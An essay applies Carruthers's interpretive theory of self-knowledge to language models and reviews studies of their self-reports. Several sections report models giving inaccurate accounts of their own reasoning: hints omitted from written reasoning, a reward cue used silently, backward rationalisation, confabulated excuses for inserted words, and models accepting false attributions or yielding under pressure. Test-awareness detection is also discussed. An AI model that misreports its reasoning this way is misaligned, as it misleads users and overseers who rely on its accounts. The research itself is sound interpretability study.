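Carruthers's ISA theory is about people, and its main claim is about what information reaches the mindreading faculty. To apply it to a language model, we have to say what corresponds to the faculty's knowledge of minds, what corresponds to its evidence, and what the model would be accessing if it had direct access. We can then use the theory to predict which self-reports a model will get right.

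### Matching the parts

A language model can learn in pre-training the shared beliefs about causes that people use to explain their choices. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The six steps it described included picturing elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though Gemini couldn't read anything aloud.

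Comșa and Shanahan think the description is most likely an imitation of how human writers talk about their work, but they allow that parts of it could be loosely true. For example, "thinking about" the features of elephants might correspond to activations that represent those features. The rhymes in the first lines also influenced the later ones, because those lines were already in the context.

On the ISA theory, people learn what they think largely by interpreting their inner speech. The closest thing in a model is the text it has already generated, which it takes as input when generating the next token. The similarity is greatest when that text is reasoning the model writes before its answer and the user can't see it.

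A language model might have direct access to the activations behind its choices, because its explanation of a choice can draw on them as well as on the resulting words. Carruthers argues that human judgements have no such route to the mindreading faculty. A model does have this route, but we don't know whether training has led it to use the route for self-reports.

The comparison breaks down in two places. First, developers directly shape how a model describes itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested several versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Some older versions were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better. Both a missing report and a correct one can therefore result from training in how to talk about oneself. Lindsey points out that a model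 may accurately describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own workings.

The other difference is that a model has no sensory channel separate from its thoughts. The ISA theory needs a boundary between sensory information, which reaches the mindreading faculty, and judgements and decisions, which don't. In a model, a single activation can contain both the input and what the model has worked out from it. Carruthers's exemption for sensations therefore has no clear counterpart in a model, and we can't test whether a model receives "only sensory evidence" about itself. We can test the narrower question of whether its self-reports depend on anything an outsider couldn't get from the text.

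### The same text gives the same state

Unless someone intervenes, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. A second copy of the model has the same weights, so if it reads the same text, it will compute the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Randomness in how the program picks tokens doesn't change this, because each token it picks becomes part of the text.

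Suppose a model recommends a hotel, and the user pastes the entire conversation into a second copy of the model and asks both copies to explain the recommendation. The copies are in the same state, so they assign the same probabilities to every possible answer. The second copy can't serve as an outside observer, because any traces the first has of the computation behind the recommendation are also in the second, even though it never recommended anything.

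A different model is a much more useful observer. Its weights are different, so it computes different activations from the same text, but it has the same public evidence. If it explains the recommendation as accurately as the original model does, the original has shown no sign of privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which researchers would train a separate model to predict the original model's responses. The observer needs to see everything in the context, including the developer's instructions and any hidden reasoning. Otherwise it may do worse because it has read less.

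If the original model explained itself better than the observer did, the reason might be that the observer is worse at explaining anything, so the two models should be about equally capable. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a subtler problem. They discuss studies in which models trained to describe activations explained their own better than other models could. They argue that this follows from the design, because a model already computes in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate it. The advantage is real, but it doesn't show that the model has a special process for examining itself.

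Privileged access also means something slightly different for a language model than for a person. Every copy of the model would share it, and researchers with the model's files can read its activations too. At most, the model can have an easier or more reliable way to learn about its own states than outsiders have.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis, the nearest equivalent of the ISA theory, is that a model's self-reports come only from the text in its context and learned theories about how people and language models work. The rival hypothesis is that self-reports also draw on internal states that an outsider couldn't infer from the text. Under both, activations produce every report, since a model can't read text without them. The hypotheses differ on whether a report about a choice depends on the particular activations that produced that choice.

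| Test | Text and learned theories only | Internal states as well |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable model explains the choice from the same text | It is as accurate as the original model | The original model is more accurate |
| Researchers change an activation but not the text | The report changes only after the generated text has given the change away | The report can change before then |
| The text gives misleading signs of the state | The report follows the signs | The report partly follows the state |
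| An implausible cause made the difference | The report names a more plausible cause | The report sometimes names the real cause |

Concept injection is the kind of test described in the second row. Researchers add the activation pattern for a known concept to a running model, then ask the model whether it detects anything.

Results that favour the second hypothesis don't always show that a model has examined its own states. If a user asks a model whether it believes that whales are mammals, it can give a grounded report using only what it has learned about whales, as people do according to outward-looking accounts of self-knowledge.

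Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a model predicting its own behaviour might work out the answer it would give and then describe that answer. Reports about causes and processes are more informative, because thinking about a subject doesn't reveal what led to a belief or choice.

A model might also draw on its internal states for some kinds of self-report but not others, so one positive result wouldn't show that all its self-reports draw on them.

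### Four definitions and one example

Researchers disagree about which of these processes to call introspection. Their definitions are easiest to compare on a single case, a model that judges its own sampling temperature.

Temperature is a setting that controls how readily the program picks unlikely tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first token has a 67 per cent chance of being picked. At 0.5 its chance rises to 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 51 per cent. The text therefore goes from predictable to erratic as the temperature rises.

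The program applies the temperature after the last layer, so the setting doesn't affect the activations that produced the scores. It can affect later activations only through the tokens the program picks. Even a model with perfect access to its own activations would have to infer its temperature from its text, much as Carruthers thinks people infer their decisions from inner speech.

Comșa and Shanahan first asked an older version of Gemini to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, and some answers confused the setting with body temperature. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

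"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) counts a model's answers about its own sampling temperature as introspection when the model infers the temperature from a sentence it has just written. The paper defines a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature influenced the sentence, and the sentence influenced the answer. Comsa and Shanahan call the definition "lightweight" because it doesn't require immediate or privileged access. They connect it with theories on which people understand themselves by applying the theory of mind they use to understand others. They didn't measure how often the model's answers were right.

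Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, then wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected. On their definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process that may be imperfect but is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

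They repeated the elephant test with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures. Strange text is usually a sign of high temperature, and the models' reports followed that sign even when the prompt had asked for strange text, as the first hypothesis predicts.

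In a second study, Song and colleagues found that models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did. But neither kind of judgement was better than guessing, so the comparison reveals little about whether models have better access to their own states. Models were also unlikely to have privileged access to temperature, since it affects their activations only through the text. The studies give good reason not to rely on the lightweight definition, but they provide little evidence about whether models can report other internal states.

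The condition limiting the third party's computation is sensible, because an outsider with enough time and computing power could find out almost anything about a model. But it also needs to restrict who counts as a third party. Someone who ran a copy of the model on the same text would get equally reliable reports with the same amount of computation, so if that person counted, no model could introspect. Song and colleagues specify a third party "without special knowledge of the situation", which may be meant to exclude such cases.

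Lindsey sets out four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is correct.
2. **Grounding.** The description would change if the state were different.
3. **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the model, and not by way of text the model has already produced.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it, so the report isn't just the state turned directly into words.

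A judgement of temperature might meet the first two, but it fails the third because it relies on the sentence about elephants. Lindsey explains the fourth with an imaginary case. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The answer is true, but nothing in the model registered the thought before the word came out. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because stimulating those neurons doesn't by itself make it answer "yes". Lindsey admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

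Singh and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for a model's self-report to count as introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, which is their version of privileged access. It must also involve second-order computation, in which the model uses a representation of its own processing and not just the processing. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a sentence fails the first condition, since anyone can read the sentence.

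Their second condition is hard to test. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in an activation get too large. The rule could detect tampering reliably, but it would be no more self-monitoring than a metal strip that bends when warm. They think a real monitor should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and that other processes should use its output, for example to make an answer more cautious. They offer these as signs of self-monitoring, not proof.

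| Definition | What it requires | Is judging temperature from one's own text introspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report that the state caused | Yes, when the temperature led to a correct answer |
| Song and colleagues | More reliability than a third party could get at equal or lower cost | No |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation | No, because it depends on earlier output |
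| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | No, because the text is enough |

The stricter definitions help us decide what a model's reports can add to outside tests. But if Carruthers is right about people, these definitions don't distinguish what people do from what models do. A woman who learns what she has decided by interpreting a sentence in her inner speech is in much the same position as a model that interprets its own hidden reasoning. Lindsey's third criterion would exclude the model, because its reasoning is text it has already produced. Singh and colleagues avoid this difficulty by saying they are testing for a dedicated capacity to inspect internal states. They mention Carruthers's inferential view separately, as easier to satisfy.

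### Something like global broadcast

Carruthers thinks that the human brain broadcasts only sensory information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude models have something similar to global broadcast, and that it carries more than a record of the input.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what an activation disposes a model to say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one context. Applied to any activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to produce, now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such words can capture. It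 accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the full activation patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the outside part, even though the outside part made up about 93 per cent of the pattern.

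The J-space also held results that did not appear anywhere in the text. The model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

Other information guided the model's output without entering the J-space. Given a passage that called for an adjective next, the model supplied one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. People can similarly use a rule of grammar without being able to state it. The result also suggests how a model could confabulate, since information could shape an answer without being in a form the model can easily report.

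These findings don't clearly support either side of the human debate. The intermediate "nine" looks like a thought that the model has made widely available without first putting it into text. That is closer to direct access than Carruthers allows for human judgements. But the lens finds only patterns that it can match to words, so we might equally compare the J-space to inner speech.

Reporting something in the J-space doesn't require self-monitoring either. The model could name rugby because "Rugby" is available to its output, without representing that it is thinking of rugby. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, its J-space contained words such as "imagine" and "thinking" alongside "fruit". These words loosely resemble the tags that Rey proposed for human attitudes, but they may only reflect the instruction.

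Anthropic, where the study was done, invited outside experts to comment on it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues distinguish global availability from self-monitoring. They see clear signs of global availability in Claude and preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also stress that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. The text a transformer generates is fed back to it as input, but this loop only partly makes up for the difference.

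In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers distinguish three claims. They find strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest claim, that Claude has the workspace described in theories of the brain, would also require specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the model has no obviously separable input processors. The evidence therefore supports selective availability, which is compatible with both hypotheses about self-reports.

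### Could a model introspect at all?

Some philosophers think no experiment of this kind could show introspection in current models. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova gives three arguments for this view, each meant to work even if the previous one fails.

She first argues that introspection needs a subject who persists while it happens. A chatbot seems to be one continuous speaker, but each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and different data centres may handle different steps. She compares the chatbot's persona to a fictional character whose diary is full of self-examination. The character can't introspect because it doesn't exist.

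Comșa and Shanahan had partly anticipated this problem by asking for the sentence and the judgement within a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. Whether that is enough depends on how much continuity introspection needs. A person with severe amnesia can presumably still notice a headache, so a report of a current state may need very little continuity, though a report about a choice made ten messages earlier would need more.

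Zakharova's second argument starts from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's view that someone who introspects can't be wrong about whose state she is aware of. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because the sentence would support the same judgement about any model that had written it. If a user pastes in another model's conversation, for example, the model reading it may "explain" a recommendation it never made.

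This is a strong objection to calling the temperature case introspection. But on Carruthers's view, people can occasionally make the same mistake about their attitudes, so he wouldn't accept that all self-knowledge must be immune to it. The argument also targets reports based on public text, and it would need further support to rule out reports that depend on activations in the way the second hypothesis describes.

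The third argument is that lightweight definitions count too many things as introspection. Zakharova criticises François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, among others, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour. She argues that this kind of self-regulation is everywhere in complex systems, including many that clearly don't introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat, for example, has no mental states to represent. But then someone has to show that a language model has mental states, which is also in dispute.

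The philosopher Robert Long takes the opposite side. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), he argued in a 2023 paper that language models aren't inherently incapable of introspection and proposed training them to do it. He accepted, according to Comșa and Shanahan, that their ordinary self-reports were unreliable, but he thought their ability to model their own uncertainty was already a rudimentary form of introspection. Training them to predict their own internal states could build on this.

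Uncertainty is a promising place to start, because researchers can check a model's confidence against whether its answers are correct. But a model's confidence, like a person's, might come from cues such as how familiar a question looks. Accurate confidence judgements alone wouldn't show that the model had inspected the process behind its answer.

Long and Ethan Perez also suggested training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the skill would carry over to questions they can't, such as whether a model has preferences that matter morally. Comșa and Shanahan worry that this could produce a "mysterious" faculty whose causal links to the model's states nobody could trace. The worry is serious for reports about consciousness, which researchers have no agreed way to check, but less so for reports about what influenced a choice, because researchers can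 change the influence and see whether the report changes with it.

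## Language models that misreport their own reasons and choices

To check a model's explanation of an answer, researchers need to know how the model produced it, which they can sometimes trace inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two numbers, and found that it describes a different method from the one it uses.

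### Adding 36 and 59

When the researchers asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59, it answered 95 without writing out any steps. It ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other found only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the results. If the estimate put the total between 88 and 97, for example, the answer had to be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5.

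The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model hadn't used it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights that nobody wrote out, and nothing made its explanation match the resulting method.

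This is the closest machine counterpart to what Nisbett and Wilson found. The model said it had carried the one, which is the usual theory of how people add. The theory is sound, but it doesn't describe how the model added. Anyone who saw only the sum and the answer would probably have given the same explanation.

The model may also have taken the question as a request to show that 95 is correct. Similarly, a woman who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 may count up in eights when a child asks how she got the answer. To separate these possibilities, researchers could tell the model that they want to know about its internal computation and see whether its explanation changes. If it still described carrying, its report would be ungrounded, though one such failure wouldn't show that the model has no access to its methods in general.

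Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers build such traces from a more readable replacement model trained to imitate the original. The trace is therefore a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there. In another example from the same research, the model was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace showed a pattern for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced this pattern with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the trace, because a wrong trace would tend to predict changes that don't happen.

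### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also test whether the reasoning that a model writes before its answer mentions what influenced that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots several multiple-choice questions with their answers, followed by a new question. In some prompts, they rearranged the options so that the correct answer to every earlier question was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question, even when it was wrong. In other prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned either influence.

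One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the pattern of (A) answers, a model reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, so the sentence was plausible. With the pattern, and with "implausible" as option (A), it reasoned that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, so the sentence was implausible. As with the shoppers choosing stockings, position influenced the choice, but the explanation gave a more respectable reason.

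Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' reasoning mentions a hint that they used. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

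This improves on Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio, which relied on group totals to estimate how many people a cue had influenced. Researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, so they can identify which answers the hint probably changed. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Unlike a shopper's explanation, written reasoning can help produce the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues traced a case where it did. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. Instead, it divided the 4 from the prompt by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4.

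The multiplication was a real step towards the answer, but the text left out where the 0.8 had come from. This resembles the shopper who did compare the stockings but didn't know the reason for choosing the last pair. In other cases, the written steps may have little effect on the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answers often stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld observe that when this happens, the answer can't have depended on those steps.

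None of this proves that the models lacked access to the hint's influence. The explanations in a model's training text normally cite evidence about the subject, not a remark by the person asking, so a model could omit the hint because it learned that style of explanation. The omission would then tell us little about what the model could report if someone asked it directly.

A model can fail to mention information that changed its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. In some runs, the developer's instructions contained a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without this line, but almost always gave an even one with it, and never mentioned the reward.

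The researchers warn that this behaviour depended heavily on the exact prompt. They also didn't ask the model for a reason, so it left out a cause without inventing one. Nisbett and Wilson's theory is about how people explain themselves when asked, so an omission alone isn't enough to show that the theory applies to the model.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Researchers can also misreport a model's choice to it, as the card swap did with people. Wu, whose annotators missed most swaps, tried this on fifteen models from eight companies. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one in each pair and justified its choice. The user's next message then took one of three forms:

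- In the misattribution condition, the user calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate.
- In the control condition, the user used the same words but named the answer the model had really chosen.
- In the pressure condition, the user named the right answer but called the other one much better and urged the model to reconsider.

Nine models accepted no more than 1.5 per cent of the misattributions, and the other six accepted between 4.1 and 33 per cent. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 had picked the answer meant to move the conversation towards practical steps, and had called the other vague and repetitive. When the user said it had picked the other answer, it praised that answer for being specific and called its original choice confusing.

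The high detection rates don't show introspection, because the model's choice and justification were still in its context. Another model could have read the same conversation and spotted the mistake. A participant in the card experiment could have done as well if she had watched a video of herself pointing.

To see how much the models relied on their justifications, Wu ran a version in which they first replied with only a letter. Acceptance of the misattributions rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case, accepting 51.7 per cent, up from 1.5 per cent. Six models detected nearly all the misattributions in both versions.

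The letter was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 had all the evidence it needed. Wu suggests that some models match the user's claim against the text they wrote earlier, while others go back to the original answers. Losing the justification would mainly affect the matchers. It also removed an argument for the original choice, which may have made it easier to go along with the user. (Wu had stripped out any longer reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced before replying, so the model couldn't consult that in either version.)

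Models gave in far more often under pressure, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4 per cent across thirteen models. Wu excluded two others because a coding error had added a misattribution to their pressure condition. Giving in here isn't misreporting, since the user asked the model to reconsider and it did, but it makes the misattribution results harder to interpret. If a user thanks a model for preferring an answer and asks what makes that answer stronger, a compliant model may argue for it even when the context shows that the model chose a different one.

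Wu found that models were more likely to accept a misattribution if they had picked the answer human annotators had rejected. He treated these picks as weak preferences. But a model can strongly prefer an answer that people disliked, so a better measure would use the probability the model assigned to each option.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in this way in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities to Google's Gemma 3 12B. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes adding advice they had invented and attributed to another model. This second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't see the original and 13.1 per cent of the time when it could.

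Replacing the answer also removes any activations the model computed from it, so the model starts the second round with no trace of having chosen. Its preference for an earlier choice therefore came from seeing that choice in the text. Bem's self-perception theory describes something similar in people, who infer from having picked an option that they must favour it.

The models were also too sensitive to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time recommends A. By the rules of probability, the model's confidence in B should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues found that models departed from this calculation by giving opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. A model can keep a choice it sees in the conversation but abandon it as soon as someone objects.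 Both tendencies would fit Wu's results even if the model had no private access to its choice.

### Reporting a choice that never took place

People in the card swap had made a real choice before they misreported it, but Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, got models to report choices they had never made. The study gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options. Each model was told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and was later asked which option it had chosen.

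Every run had the same text up to "DONE", so every run was in the same state at that point. One run could not have contained a secret 3 while another contained a secret 7. Yet the answers were spread across all ten options, so the differences must have arisen when the program picked the tokens of the answer.

This rules out a choice that differed between runs, but it doesn't quite rule out one that was the same in every run. If both models had chosen 7 every time, their states would also have been identical. But their later answers should then have clustered on 7, and they didn't.

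The models could stick to a secret choice when one existed. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. In another condition, the program let the model pick an option and added the pick to the conversation. The model's later answers matched the pick about 99 per cent of the time. The model also gave explanations that fit the pick, although no reason for it had existed beforehand. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, such as the option being an even number, the model gave that reason.

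Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers treat a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Another group had repeatedly asked models about a secret and concluded that the models' beliefs were drifting because their answers changed during the conversation. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when no secret had been chosen, but it almost disappeared when the instructions had set one.

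Carruthers's theory predicts that people will sometimes believe they made a decision when they made none, but the human evidence for this is poor. The models' reports are a less clear case than they seem, because the question "Which option did you choose?" required an option number as the answer. A model that followed the instructions couldn't reply that it hadn't chosen anything. The result does show that a model can report a choice it never made. Researchers would have to let models answer freely to find out whether they would volunteer the false claim.

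The finding also depends on the models having nowhere to record a choice. A model that writes hidden reasoning could name an option there before replying "DONE". Different runs would then contain different choices, and the model could later report its choice correctly by reading that reasoning.

### Words that the model didn't write

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice interference with their own replies. Nineteen models answered 100 simple factual questions. Every time a model wrote "the", the program running it immediately replaced the word with a fixed substitute, such as "canoe" or "lantern", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model answered every question with each of 101 substitutes (100 random words and the phrase "Mandela effect"), for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

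Three of the nineteen models also judged all the replies by majority vote. They recorded whether the model remarked on the odd word, whether its reply became incoherent or fixated on the word, and whether it still gave the correct answer. All three could be true of the same reply.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it produced. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.25 has 1.39. The table compares the eight tokens after each substitution with the model's normal answer to the same question.

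| Model | Remarked on the word | Derailed | Correct answer | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 82% | 32% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1% | 79% | 36% | 0.06 |

Surprisal rose in all nineteen models. A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of the next token fell by about 42 per cent, and a rise of 0.06 means it fell by about 6 per cent. But the models with the largest rises weren't the ones that remarked on the odd word most often.

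Overall, fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies stated that a word had been replaced, and no model's rate exceeded 1.3 per cent. When replies did mention the odd word, they usually gave it an innocent explanation. After the program inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another model attributed the word to a typing error in the user's question, and a third said it had been trying to be playful.

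Cetoli sees the gap between surprisal and the content of the replies as the central result. But a rise in surprisal doesn't show that a model has detected interference. Nonsense makes the next word harder to predict regardless of who wrote the nonsense, so surprisal might rise just as much if the odd words were in the user's message.

The invented explanations fit Nisbett and Wilson's account better. In ordinary use, the model writes everything in its part of the conversation, so a slip or a joke is the most plausible cause of a stray "rowboat". But the model had evidence against this in its earlier activations, which had presumably given "rowboat" almost no chance of being the next word. It could have used this evidence to report that it hadn't chosen the word, but it seems to have relied on the text alone.

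The test makes a correct report unusually difficult, though. An explanation of what had happened would probably need the word "the", which the program would replace again. One reply read, "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word." The models were also fairly small, because each had to run on a single graphics card, and they had no reason to suspect tampering.

Cetoli expected the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share, to give models a clue, but it didn't help much. Models remarked on it in 22 per cent of replies, compared with 16 per cent for the random words, but they also derailed more often, in 89 per cent of replies compared with 78.

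### Explanations from a second system

If a model's own explanations are unreliable, researchers can train another system to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such a system, a natural language autoencoder, from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study. It works as follows:

1. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a short description in English.
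2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the reproduction.

The researchers compare the reconstructor's error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. If the guess has an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.3, the system has captured 70 per cent of the variation. For three Claude models, the figure was between 60 and 80 per cent.

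The two parts could score well without readable descriptions by developing a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from what it had learned. Another model's summaries therefore shaped what the verbaliser's descriptions contained from the start.

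The descriptions can still capture information the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

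But the descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model had read. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

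Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness comes from the way the system is scored. To reproduce an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, which need not include what the activation does. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reproduce the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be deleted or replaced by a false one with little effect on the score.

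An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives this some support. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that the score rises with closeness to the subject, and with truth only because true claims tend to be closer. All the claims were about the text the model had read, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

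*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a more direct test, in which some verbalisers began with implausible descriptions, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. Training raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. Among verbalisers that began with plausible descriptions, the share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. These results may not hold for larger systems, but they suggest that much of the descriptions' plausibility comes from how the verbaliser starts out.

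The odd-number result is harder for the critics to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions stating that even numbers earned a reward and changed "reward" to "penalty". When they applied the difference between the two versions to Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit had not introduced any new number, so the researchers concluded that they had changed the model's belief about the reward.

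Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit might work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so it shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that the activation is a belief. This limit is fair. Still, the description implied that the model would behave differently if the reward became a penalty, and it did. That change in behaviour is evidence a high reconstruction score couldn't have provided.

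In a natural language autoencoder, a separate network called the verbaliser writes the description, so it isn't strictly a self-report. The comparison with people is still useful, because the verbaliser has information that a reader of the conversation lacks but must interpret it using what it has learned about how models and people think. Šekrst and Geld liken the verbaliser to the mindreading faculty in Carruthers's theory, and add that readers easily mistake its interpretations for the model's own testimony.

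The problem is worst for the question researchers most want answered, which is whether a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs of this in Claude. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But an activation that responded only to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern, even if Claude had no belief about being tested.

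Šekrst and Geld therefore want each description to separate the claims that identify an activation from the claims that explain it. Researchers could then edit an explanatory claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model does what the claim predicts.

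## Tests for access that an outside observer lacks

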